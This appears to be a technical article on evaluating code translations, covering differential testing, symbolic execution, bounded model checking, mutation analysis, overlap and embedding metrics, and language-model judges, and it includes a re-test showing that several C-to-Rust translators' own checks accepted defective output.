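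The study found five other kinds of silent error. In one, the original used 128 parallel threads to fill 768 columns. The translation looped over the number of threads instead of the number of columns, so it never wrote 640 of the columns. In another, a row index and a column index became the same expression, so the translation computed only the diagonal of a grid. The developers' inputs had revealed none of these errors.

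For three programs, including *lif*, the original CUDA code failed its built-in check on some generated inputs while translations passed. In such cases, the evaluator has to determine whether the original's result is defined behaviour, which a faithful translation should reproduce, or an accident, such as one caused by two threads writing to the same memory location.

These results measure how reliable a translator is. A failure on an edited version doesn't prove that the translation of the unedited program is wrong. The testing also takes a lot of computing time. *Kaizen* used about 2.5 hours on each of 1,583 versions, or nearly 4,000 processor hours.

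*Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs* (2026) compares translations with each other instead of with the original. In its example, a traffic-light program changes the light and switches a loudspeaker on or off, and the order doesn't matter. The tester swaps the two statements, translates both versions to C, and checks that the compiled programs give the same output. This works even if the source program can't run, but it misses any error that the translator makes every time. For example, a translator that always turns C++'s `/` into Python's `/` would make the same error in `(lo + hi) / 2` and `(hi + lo) / 2`, so the results would agree.

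### Symbolic execution

Two 32-bit arguments have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which would take over 580,000 years to test at a million per second. Symbolic execution covers many inputs at once by running the program with unknowns such as *x* and *y* in place of numbers. When it reaches a condition, it follows both branches and records what must be true of the unknowns for each. A program called a solver then looks for numbers that meet all the requirements of a path.

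For a fault that appears only when *x* equals 123,456,789, the solver gets the number from the condition. It can also search for a difference between two programs. To compare the C++ `mid` with the reference, we would ask for values of `lo` and `hi` such that the sum doesn't overflow and the two results differ. Any pair with a negative odd sum, such as −1 and 0, is a solution. No solution exists for B, which proves that it agrees with the original on every valid input.

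*RustAssure* applies this method to C functions and their Rust translations. It found, among other errors, a translated function that returned the digits of a value while the original returned the rest of the value, and another that gave wrong results for invalid Unicode text.

Entin and colleagues used symbolic execution to generate test inputs for repair. No open tool supports COBOL, so they applied KLEE, a tool for C, to the C code that GnuCOBOL produces. KLEE's inputs covered slightly fewer lines than those written by language models (85% against about 88%), but led to better repairs with all four models. The repairs were probably better because KLEE produced more awkward values, such as control characters, which line coverage doesn't measure.

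The main limit is the number of paths through the program. Thirty independent `if` statements create over a billion paths, and each pass through a loop can multiply that number. Entin and colleagues gave KLEE up to 20 minutes per program and got tests for 292 of the 319 programs. Conditions that multiply unknowns together are also hard for solvers to handle.

Library calls are another difficulty, because the tool needs either the library's code or a description of what it does. According to Hassnain, *RustAssure*'s check of individual functions replaces calls through function pointers with dummy code, so it can't check the arguments a translation passes in those calls. Memory layout is also a difficulty, because a C array and a Rust `Vec` may store the same numbers differently, and the checker needs a mapping between the two.

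### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker turns the whole program into one logical formula, with a limit on how many times each loop can run. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain the method with a Rust function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its loop is:

```rust
while b != 0 {
    let t = b;
    b = a % b;
    a = t;
}
```

With a limit of two, the checker replaces the loop with two nested copies and a final assertion:

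```text
if b != 0 { t = b; b = a % b; a = t;
    if b != 0 { t = b; b = a % b; a = t;
        assert(b == 0)
    }
}
```

A solver then searches for an input that breaks at least one assertion in the formula. If it finds one, the evaluator has a concrete failing input. If the final assertion can fail, some inputs need more than two passes and the limit is too low. If no assertion can fail, the result holds for all inputs. To check a translation, the evaluator adds an assertion that both versions return the same value. The translator VERT does this with a Rust copy of the C program.

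The greatest-common-divisor loop needs at most 93 passes for 64-bit numbers, so Delmas and colleagues set the limit to 94. The resulting formula was so large that the check hadn't finished after an hour. Loops whose number of passes depends on the input may have no practical limit that covers every case.

One way around this is to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The checker can then verify one general pass instead of 94 specific ones. This took 0.54 seconds, but it proved only that the result is greater than zero, because the solver couldn't prove that the result divides both inputs. A function that always returned 1 would also pass, so this check doesn't show that the function returns the right result.

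The evaluator also has to tell the checker which inputs to consider, for example by assuming that `lo + hi` doesn't overflow. Delmas and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can rule out every input, in which case the check succeeds without testing anything.

### Proofs without a limit

In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) remove the limit on loops by proving translations correct. They compile both programs to the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler tools. AI agents then write a proof that the Rust program can do only what the C program is allowed to do. Rocq, an established proof checker, verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the agents.

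This one-way definition also covers undefined behaviour. If the C program's behaviour is undefined on an input, the Rust program can do anything on that input and still count as correct.

Kim and colleagues tested 519 translations of C programs from VERT's test set. They proved 486 correct, found three wrong and left 30 undecided. For the three wrong translations, they found failing inputs that neither VERT nor *RustAssure* finds. Each check took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. The method handles programs with one public function. The proofs depend on Kim and colleagues' descriptions of library functions and of LLVM's language, so a mistake in those descriptions could make a wrong translation look correct. *Heimdall* (2026), which checks translations of small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, addresses a similar risk by comparing its symbolic engine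 with the kernel.

### Translating back again

A round-trip check translates the program into the target language and back, then runs the original program's tests on the result. Only the original language needs a test harness, so nobody has to convert values between languages. While training CoTran, Jana and colleagues translated Java to Python and back to Java, then ran tests that a symbolic execution tool had generated from the original Java.

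A round-trip check tests two translators at once. *SemMT* (2020), which used round trips to test the translation of human languages, notes that a failure doesn't show which direction caused it. A correct Python version can fail the check because of a mistake in translating it back to Java.

Passes are even less reliable, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a translator might produce candidate A by copying the division operator in `mid` unchanged. If the return translator also copies the operator, the result is identical to the original C++ function. It passes every test, even though the Python version returns 1.5 for (1, 2).

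Translating the code back into the original language can also remove an error, because the model writes what such code normally looks like. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) uses this effect to repair faulty programs by translating them into another language and back. The effect is a drawback when checking a translation, because the tests then run on code that no longer has the fault.

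As an invented example, suppose a translator gets 800 of 1,000 functions right, and the return translator preserves 90% of the correct ones and accidentally repairs half of the faulty ones. Then 820 functions pass the round trip, which is close to the 800 that were translated correctly, but 100 of those that pass are faulty. Of the 180 that fail, 80 are correct.

In the extreme case, the forward model returns the source program unchanged. The return model can then pass every test by copying what it receives, as *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) points out. Checking that the intermediate version is valid code in the target language catches most such cases. Jana and colleagues did this for Python with an analysis tool called pylint. This check wouldn't catch candidate A, however, which would require running the Python version itself.

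## How to measure what an execution check misses

Passing a differential test shows only that the translation matched the original program on the inputs tested and the outputs compared. A harness that compares no outputs passes every translation, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish that harness from a thorough one.

Evaluators can measure what an execution check misses by running it on translations that contain deliberate errors. They usually take a translation that passes, add one small error, and run the check again. Testers call this mutation analysis, and each altered program is a mutant.

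### Planting errors in `mid`

Candidate B, which returns `int((lo + hi) / 2)`, matches the C++ midpoint function. The table shows six changes to it and what each version returns for three inputs.

| Version | (0, 0) | (2, 4) | (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ original | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| `+` becomes `-` | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| `/` becomes `*` | 0 | 12 | −6 |
| 2 becomes 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 becomes 1 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
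| `/` becomes `//` | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| `lo + hi` becomes `hi + lo` | 0 | 3 | −1 |

A harness that tests only (0, 0) runs the whole function but catches none of the changes. The input (2, 4) catches four, (−3, 0) catches three, and the two together catch five.

No input can catch the last change, because it doesn't affect the result. Testers call such a version an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the total. Guizzo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation analysis for evaluating code translation*, give the standard formula:

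mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here the score is 5 ÷ (6 − 1), or 100%. If the evaluator forgot to exclude the last change, the score would be 83%, and the harness would seem incomplete even though no additional input could raise the score.

### Errors that change nothing

Program equivalence is undecidable, so no procedure can find every equivalent mutant. A compiler can find some of them, because two programs that compile to the same machine code behave the same. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) used a tool based on this idea to remove equivalent and duplicate mutants.

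Another option is to keep only the mutants that a separate tool has shown to behave differently. This inflates the score, because it also removes real errors that are hard to trigger.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator includes planted errors in code that no test executes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26.09% with these errors in the total and 41.38% without them, for the same run. The lower figure is more useful for a translation check, because the check would also miss a translator's mistake in that code.

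### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary bugs, not translation errors. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a study of 357 real faults in five applications, in which 73% were coupled to common kinds of planted error. This means roughly that tests able to detect one tend to detect the other. Another 17% were coupled to no planted error. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a 2022 study still found high rates of coupling across more projects and types of fault.

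*Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a less favourable result: mutation scores correlate only weakly with how well tests detect real faults once researchers control for the size of the test suite. Larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two measures can rise together even if neither predicts the other well.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard planted errors may include too many simple arithmetic and logic mistakes and too few mistakes in algorithms and data structures. Many translation errors, such as a number type that is too narrow, come from differences between languages, and swapping operators seldom produces them. An evaluator of Python-to-Java translations should therefore also plant language-specific errors, for example by replacing `Math.floorMod` with `%`.

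*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes how some researchers use machine learning to plant errors whose text resembles that of real ones. But similar text is weak evidence that two errors behave alike, for the same reason that a high BLEU score is weak evidence that a translation works.

A low mutation score is more informative than a high one, because a harness that misses a swapped `+` will probably miss subtler mistakes, while a harness that catches every swapped operator may still miss them.

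### Who tests their checks

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C to Rust and found only one, *Heimdall*, whose developers had tested their check on translations known to be wrong. They altered one field of a compiled program at a time and used a separate interpreter to confirm that the behaviour had changed. The check caught all 119 altered programs. If these were a random sample of such errors, the check's miss rate would probably be below 2.5%.

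*Heimdall* also tested its checker by comparing programs with themselves, and the checker reported no difference in any of 359 comparisons. This test is needed because a checker that always reported a difference would also catch every planted error. A harder test would use pairs of programs that are written differently but behave the same.

Some developers plant errors but don't report what share of them their final tests catch. For example, Saxena, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a pipeline that revises its generated tests whenever a planted error gets past them. The researchers then assume that the final tests are sufficient.

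Hassnain also checked whether the systems were evaluated on new inputs. In 25 of the 34, the language model revises its translation after the system runs it on some inputs. Only six of those 25 have reported results on inputs that were never used for revision. Results for the other 19 may partly reflect how well the model fitted its code to the test inputs.

### Eleven translators tested again

The developers of eleven systems had released both the original C and their Rust translations in a form that Hassnain could run. Differential testing of the Rust against the C found defective translations in all eleven releases.

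Each cause counts as one defect, however many inputs it affects, and a translation can have several defects. The last column gives the share of planted errors that Hassnain's own harness caught. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Translator | Translations tested | Defective | Defects | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 50 | 48 | at least 78% (whole numbers), 60% (arrays and decimals) |
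| FLOURINE | 286 files | 6 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 57 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 17 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 6 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 programs | 3 | 9 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | 1 | no record | – |
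| Syzygy | 1 program | 1 | 1 | no record | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |

Of the 160 defects, 93 cause wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the Rust code follows a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code. The remaining defect involves right-shifting a negative number.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposes the defect. Testing more inputs doesn't help if they all come from a range where the defect doesn't appear. Syzygy reports that its translated compressor passed a million random inputs of at least 10 characters. On an empty input, which those tests excluded, the C program writes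 a final block but the Rust translation writes nothing.

In three of the other five cases, the check ran an exposing input but compared only part of the result:

- A poker program translated by SACTOR contained a placeholder that returned "true" for every card. The test printed a failure message but exited with the code for success, and the check read only the exit code.
- C2SaferRust's version of `head` lost 4,095 bytes of a test's own file. The test sent the output to `/dev/full`, a special Linux file that rejects everything written to it, so there was no output to compare.
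- RustMap's version of the compressor bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, which the normal `bzip2 -d` command rejects. The check repaired each file with a recovery tool before decompressing it.

A test without assertions passes without comparing anything. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), which presents the translator Rustine, therefore reports the share of assertions that pass instead of the share of tests that pass.

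### VERT's hexagonal numbers

VERT is supposed to check each translation against a second Rust version of the program. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, make this version by compiling the original to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and converting the result to Rust by fixed rules. The copy is almost unreadable, but they treat it as reliable. They then compare the language model's translation with it in two ways:

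1. A tool called bolero runs both on random inputs. The translation passes if bolero finds no difference in 120 seconds.
2. The model checker Kani looks for any input on which they differ, up to a limit on loop passes.

Yang and colleagues report that, with Claude 2, VERT raised the share of translations passing random tests from 31% to 54% and the share passing the bounded Kani check from 1% to 42%.

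One of the C functions computes the *n*th hexagonal number, *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust translation adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*².

| *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

VERT's records list this translation as passing both checks. Hassnain found that the released Kani harness runs the Rust on the fixed value 12 and lets *n* be 0 or 1 only for the copy of the C code. The harness never reaches the assertion that the two results are equal, so the assertion can't fail. The same is true of all 90 bounded Kani passes in VERT's records.

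Fixing the assertion wouldn't have been enough here, because the harness limits *n* to 0 or 1, the only values for which *n*(2*n* − 1) equals *n*².

The released bolero command has a similar problem because it only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmarks come with any. VERT's records don't show whether the original passes came from this command or from random testing. When Hassnain ran random tests for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective integer functions, bolero reported a failure for 24. Only 6 of those failures were real differences on inputs where the C code's behaviour is defined, so bolero would have rejected most of the 24 for the wrong reason.

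A single planted error would have exposed the Kani problem. If an evaluator changes a function so it always returns the wrong answer and the check still passes, the check isn't comparing anything.

### C2SaferRust's `tail`

The Unix command `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes of a file. For a file whose lines are "one", "two", "three" and "four", those bytes are "ur" and a line break. C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines instead.

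C2SaferRust starts from a rule-based translation of the C code and has a language model rewrite it piece by piece. It keeps a rewrite only if the tests that passed at the start still pass. In one rewrite, the model stored the result of reading the `-c` option in a new local variable. The rest of the program still reads the old global variable, which is set to count lines.

C2SaferRust's log records this rewrite as passing. But when Hassnain ran the project's 27 selected tests on the released code, two failed, one because of this defect. That test could detect the error, so either the original run went wrong or the released code isn't the code that passed.

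### FLOURINE's byte packing

One C function in FLOURINE's test set packs four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46 the result is

24 + 211 × 2⁸ + 56 × 2¹⁶ + 46 × 2²⁴ = 775,475,992

The Rust version shifts each byte before converting it to a 32-bit number. Its shift operation takes the shift distance modulo the type's width in bits, so shifting an 8-bit value by 8, 16 or 24 does nothing. The function then adds the unshifted bytes and returns 337.

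FLOURINE's fuzzer caught this error and logged the file as not equivalent, but the released collection includes it among the successes. The same mismatch affects 20 of the 286 files, six of which are defective. For each of those six, the collection contains the model's first attempt instead of the later one that the fuzzer accepted. The mix-up probably doesn't affect the success rate that Eniser and colleagues published, but anyone who reuses the files as correct translations will get some wrong ones.

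This case is evidence for differential fuzzing, because the fuzzer had rejected every defective FLOURINE file that Hassnain found. Similarly, when Hassnain compared every output on ACTOR's recorded test inputs, he found defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected.

### What a low catch rate means

Hassnain's harnesses also miss errors, so 160 is a minimum. For C2SaferRust, the harness caught only 20% of 1,892 planted errors, even though it ran 8,574 test cases. If real defects were as hard to find as planted ones, the 9 that Hassnain found would imply about 45 in total. That estimate is rough, but it shows why the translator with the fewest known defects isn't necessarily the best.

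The 20% score counts mutants that may behave the same as the original code. Hassnain couldn't show that 935 of the uncaught mutants were equivalent, which suggests that about 580 others were. Without those 580, the score would be about 29%. Of the 935, 619 are in code that the inputs never reached. If we leave those out too, the harness caught just over half of the remaining mutants, so it mainly needs inputs that reach more of the code.

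The catch rate also affects how likely a passing translation is to be correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 translations each contain one error. A check that catches 20% of errors finds 2 of them, so 8 of the 98 translations that pass are faulty. A check that catches 91% finds about 9, so about 1 of the 91 that pass is faulty.

### Limits of the re-test

Hassnain could test only what developers had released. The other 23 systems in the survey may be better or worse, and the released files don't always match the published results. SACTOR's developers, for example, didn't release the translations behind their main results. Several of the systems also used older language models, so the defect counts are weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes.

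The number of defects depends on how Hassnain grouped the differences and which ones counted. A language model did the initial grouping and proposed the exclusions. Hassnain then labelled 12 cases without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample, but differed on whether to count two of the 12 cases. Hassnain also added three of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they would cover, though these three rules removed only 3 of 180 candidates.

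These problems could change the total, but they matter less for the individual defects. Each defect comes with an input that anyone can run, and Hassnain traced each one to its cause in the Rust code.

### Planting errors in the source program

Guizzo and colleagues use planted errors to test the translator instead of the check. They make a small change to the source program, translate the changed version, and run the changed version and its translation on the same inputs. The changed program is just another program to translate, so a good translator should preserve the planted error. *Kaizen* also edits source programs before translating them, but only in ways that preserve their behaviour.

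The score is the share of changed programs (mutants) whose translation gives a different output from the mutant on at least one test, so a lower score is better. Mutants equivalent to the original program are not a problem, because each mutant is compared only with its own translation. The tests don't need expected outputs, but their inputs must exist in both languages.

Guizzo and colleagues made 75,082 changed versions of 612 Java programs and kept the 52,386 that ran normally. They translated these to Python with TransCoder and with java2python, a rule-based tool. TransCoder failed on 70.44% of them and java2python on 70.64%.

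Many of these failures were not silent errors. Only 26,829 of TransCoder's translations ran without an error or timeout and gave an output for every test. If all the others counted as failures, about 42% of the translations that ran gave a wrong output. The java2python figures don't fit this way of counting, because only 13,794 of its translations ran properly, so its failure rate should be at least 73.7%.

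The choice of planted errors also raised the failure rate. Inserting `++` or `--` next to a variable made TransCoder fail 90% of the time, compared with 42% for replacing one logical operator with another. TransCoder copied Java's `--x`, which subtracts 1 from `x`, into Python, where it negates `x` twice and leaves it unchanged. This is a real translation error, but it may be rare in practice, since none of the 612 original programs used `--` in front of a variable inside an expression.

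TransCoder seemed to translate 173 original programs correctly, passing every test, but for 168 of these it failed on at least one changed version. For a typical program in this group, it failed on about 30% of the versions. Guizzo and colleagues checked one case by hand and found that the translation of the original program was correct, but the translation of every changed version failed. They suspect that TransCoder had learned to reproduce familiar programs instead of translating the code it was given.

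Planting an error can also reveal a mistake in the original translation. One Java function starts its running maximum at the smallest possible integer, −2,147,483,648, but TransCoder's Python version starts it at 0. In the existing tests, both versions always entered the loop that replaces this value, so their outputs agreed. A planted `++` made the Java version skip the loop and return the starting value, so the outputs differed. Testing the original pair with an array length of 0 should expose the same mistake without a planted error.

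TransCoder dates from 2020, and newer models may translate programs with small changes much more reliably. The method still works for testing newer models, and is particularly useful when a model may have memorised a benchmark, because the changed programs are less likely to be in its training data.

### What to report

Hassnain recommends comparing every output on inputs that the repair process never used, confirming that a verifier reaches its assertion, releasing exactly what the check accepted, and reporting how the check was tested. In practice, a report of an execution check should cover the points in the checklist for a published pass rate, such as the rule for comparing outputs and any use of the tests for repair. It should also state:

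- how many translations agreed with the source program, how many differed, and how many the harness couldn't check
- how the evaluators generated the inputs and what range they cover
- which outputs the harness compared
- for a model checker, how the evaluators confirmed that it reached the comparison
- how many errors they planted, of what kinds, and how many the check caught
- how they counted equivalent mutants, timeouts and errors in code that never ran
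- how many pairs of equivalent programs the check wrongly rejected
- whether the released files are the exact versions that passed.

A paper can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Of 1,000 translated functions, 900 matched the original on 5,000 new inputs each, 60 differed and 40 could not be run. We required exact matches for return values and for any arguments the function modified. The harness caught 430 of 500 planted errors, including 60 of the 100 that changed a number type, and rejected none of 200 equivalent pairs."

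## What to do when code cannot be run, and what running does not measure

Evtikhiev and colleagues found overlap scores unreliable when models differ only slightly, but still expected researchers to need them, for three reasons. Someone has to write tests by hand for each new language and subject area. Small models may pass so few tests that researchers can't use the results to rank them. And when two programs both fail, one may be much easier to fix than the other.

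Ren and colleagues add that running code requires particular compilers and enough computing power. The *CodeBERTScore* paper warns that model-written code can be a security threat, so evaluators should run it in an isolated sandbox. It also notes that useful fragments, such as the first line of a loop, may not parse, let alone run.

### Which of these arguments apply to translation

Most of these arguments come from code generation, where a model starts from an English description and somebody has to work out the correct outputs. In translation, the evaluator can get them by running the source program. The evaluator still has to build a test harness for each pair of languages, but can then use it for thousands of functions.

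Execution checks can take a lot of computing time. In *CodeScore*, BLEU took 26 seconds to score one set of generated programs, while running 181 tests per task took about 20,700 times as long, or roughly six days. But the tests don't depend on one another, so a hundred processors could finish them in about an hour and a half. The checks also require a compiler for the target language, which the owner needs anyway to use the translation.

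The problem with weak models is mostly sample size. If two translators get 2% and 4% of 164 functions right, or about three and seven functions, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. With 2,000 functions, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and it is clear which translator is better. An evaluator who doesn't have to write the expected answers can usually test the larger sample.

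A candidate with one missing bracket fails on every input, wherever the expected outputs come from, so execution checks don't measure how close it is to correct. Naik estimated the effort of fixing a program from its edit similarity to the reference. This measure is like RUBY's text similarity but counts changed characters instead of tokens.

CodeBERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with edit similarity, which is less impressive than it sounds because edit similarity also compares the candidate's text with the reference. For the `mid` function, edit similarity is 0.976 for candidate A and 0.870 for candidate B, although only A needs a repair. It would be better to have someone fix the candidate, then count the changes or time the work. The time would include finding the error, and finding a wrong operator may take much longer than replacing it.

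Some researchers now report CodeBLEU as a secondary measure of structure. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* says it partly captures how consistent a translation's structure and data flow are with the source program's. But CodeBLEU compares the translation with a reference in the target language, not with the source program.

The study's figures are also hard to interpret. With DeepSeek-V3, Multisage got 95.73% of translations right and scored 52.35 on CodeBLEU. A variant that used the extra information only to repair failures got 92.07% right and scored 55.37. The variant's translations were closer to the references, but that benefits a user only if the references are written in good style, which someone would have to check separately.

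### When the source program won't run

If the source program can't run, an overlap metric is often unavailable too, because a company whose old mainframe is gone usually has no reference translation. It may have old reports or transaction logs that record inputs with their outputs, and these can serve as known answers for testing the translation. An emulator may be able to run the old program. Symbolic execution and equivalence proofs need a precise description of what the program's instructions do, but not the original hardware.

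Missing dependencies are a common problem with COBOL, since many programs rely on CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. A harness can give the original and translated programs the same stand-in for a missing service, which records each request and returns a prepared reply. Comparing the requests checks the programs' own behavior, but not whether the real service would reply as the stand-in does. Fragments are often easier to handle, because an evaluator can turn many of them into runnable functions by adding a header and passing in the variables they use.

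Overlap metrics therefore have a fairly narrow use, for collections of paired functions taken from larger projects. For example, the Java and C# functions that Ren and colleagues used come from Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr. Each function has a reference translation, but many won't run without the rest of the project. An evaluator could put each candidate translation back into the C# project and run the project's tests. If that would take too long, CodeBLEU can usually at least separate a very bad translator from a good one.

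### Embeddings

Embedding metrics also compare a candidate with a reference, but they replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding tokens. CodeBERTScore compares two vectors *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

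For each token in the candidate, it finds the most similar token in the reference, and averages these similarities to get the precision *P*. Doing the same for each token in the reference gives the recall *R*. The final score is one of these:

F₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

F₃ = 10*PR* ÷ (9*P* + *R*)

F₃ gives more weight to recall than F₁ does, so it penalises a candidate more for leaving things out. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, F₁ is 0.72 and F₃ is 0.62.

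*CodeBERTScore* illustrates the advantage with a Java method that finds an item's position in a collection. One candidate returns only whether the item is there. The other returns the correct position but uses a counting loop, while the reference goes through the items directly. BLEU scores the first candidate higher than the second, and CodeBERTScore does the reverse.

Naik tested whether this advantage holds more generally, using ten models' answers to 421 Python problems. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was only 0.162. If the scores of passing and failing programs followed bell curves of equal width, a passing program would score higher than a failing one about 59% of the time. Plain edit similarity did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.186.

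CodeBERTScore also gave high scores to nearly everything, with a median of about 0.80. On one of the two problem sets, the model WizardCoder passed 1.2% of the problems and CodeGemma passed 49.4%, but their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.752 and 0.749. Naik concluded that embeddings may capture the syntax of code but not whether two programs do the same thing.

### Scores trained to predict correctness

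CodeScore is a neural network trained on programs whose test results are known. It predicts the share of tests a program will pass, given a description of the task, a reference program or both.

MATCH, which Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) presented in *MATCH*, needs no reference. It turns the description and the program into vectors and uses their cosine similarity *f* as the score. When the training labels are pass or fail, it learns by minimising this loss:

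loss = 1 − *f* for a correct program, and max(0, *f* − *m*) for a wrong one

The loss for a correct program falls as its vector gets closer to the description's. A wrong program adds to the loss only if its similarity to the description exceeds the margin *m*.

The next table gives each score's Spearman correlation with correctness. ICE-Score asks a language model, here GPT-4o, to rate the program directly.

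| Test set | Study | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore | ICE-Score | CodeScore | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Java | Ghoummaid and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
| HumanEval, Python | Ghoummaid and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.31 | – | 0.70 |
| HumanEval, C++ | Ghoummaid and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.49 | – | 0.69 |
| MBPP-Eval, Python | Ghoummaid and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
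| APPS-Eval, Python | *CodeScore* | 0.15 | 0.18 | – | 0.70 | – |
| HE-Eval, Python | *CodeScore* | 0.33 | 0.32 | – | 0.66 | – |

The trained scores do much better than CodeBLEU, but most of these figures are for scores trained on other examples from the same dataset. The exception is HE-Eval, where CodeScore reached 0.66 without such training. Ghoummaid and colleagues say that MATCH's performance on entirely new kinds of task is uncertain. They also designed it to be lenient towards minor typos, which makes it poorly suited to finding a single wrong operator.

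On APPS-Eval, CodeScore had a correlation of 0.70 with a program's result on all 181 tests, while the share of the original 13 tests that the program passed had a correlation of only 0.41. On the study's other two datasets, the original tests did better than CodeScore. A trained score may therefore be useful where tests are few and weak, but an evaluator who can run the source program can generate more tests.

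None of these figures come from translation. To adapt either method, a developer would probably have to replace the description with the source program and train the network on translations already labelled as right or wrong. Getting those labels for a new pair of languages means running many translations, but the trained network could then be used in many later evaluations without running more code.

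### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the source program and the candidate translation, then gives a score or a verdict. It needs no reference translation, compiler or special training.

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on 150 translations between Java, Python, C and C++. Two programmers rated each translation from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the programmers' average ratings, and 0.81 when it scored the translations in batches over several rounds. The correlation was 0.28 for BLEU, 0.25 for CrystalBLEU and 0.34 for chrF++, the best overlap metric. The two programmers' ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses this kind of human baseline to interpret a judge's agreement with people.

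Overlap metrics did badly partly because the references came from Rosetta Code, a website with solutions to the same tasks in many languages. These solutions often worked differently from the source programs, while the models tended to follow the source line by line. The ratings also combined correctness with readability and idiomatic style. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o rates translations much as programmers do, but programmers can miss silent errors too.

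*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used test results instead of ratings. The study paired solutions that people had written independently to the same contest problems in C++, Java and Python. A pair counted as equivalent if both programs passed all the tests, and as non-equivalent if one failed. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly recognised 81–85% of equivalent pairs across languages and 87–93% of non-equivalent ones.

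Suppose a judge with the average of those rates checks 1,000 translations, of which 100 are faulty. It would accept about 744 correct translations and 10 faulty ones. About 1.3% of the accepted translations would be faulty, compared with 10% of the original set. The judge would also reject about 156 correct translations.

That estimate is probably too optimistic for translated code. A translation with one wrong operator resembles its source much more closely than two independent solutions resemble each other. o4-mini was more likely to call non-equivalent programs equivalent when their CodeBLEU similarity was high, so a model used as a judge may share some of the weakness of overlap metrics.

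Error rates also depend on problem difficulty. For programs in the same language, o4-mini wrongly accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs on the easiest problems. On the hardest, it wrongly accepted 33.3% and recognised only 54.2% of equivalent pairs. At the rates for the hardest problems, about 6.4% of accepted translations in the example would be faulty.

The verdicts were also unstable. Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about 900 pairs three times each, and its answers differed on 18% of them. They then gave 81 of its repeated mistakes to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both got the same 19 right and the same 24 wrong. Because this sample contains only cases that o4-mini failed, it doesn't show how often the newer models fail in general. Programs that ran too slowly or used too much memory also counted as failures, so some of the "non-equivalent" pairs may give the same outputs.

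An LLM judge's accuracy depends heavily on the model. Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent, including about 99% of the non-equivalent ones. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of over 2,600 Java and Python functions. Even the best, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged correctness.

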